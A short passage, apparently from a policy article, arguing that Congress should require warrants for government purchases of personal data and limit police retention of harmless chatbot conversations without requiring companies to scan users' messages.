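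But passing no legislation at all would be a mistake, because agencies could still buy personal data and companies could still voluntarily give them some conversations. Congress could require a warrant for purchased data, a rule Amodei supports, and limit how long the police keep a conversation that turns out to be harmless. Neither measure would require companies to search their users' messages.
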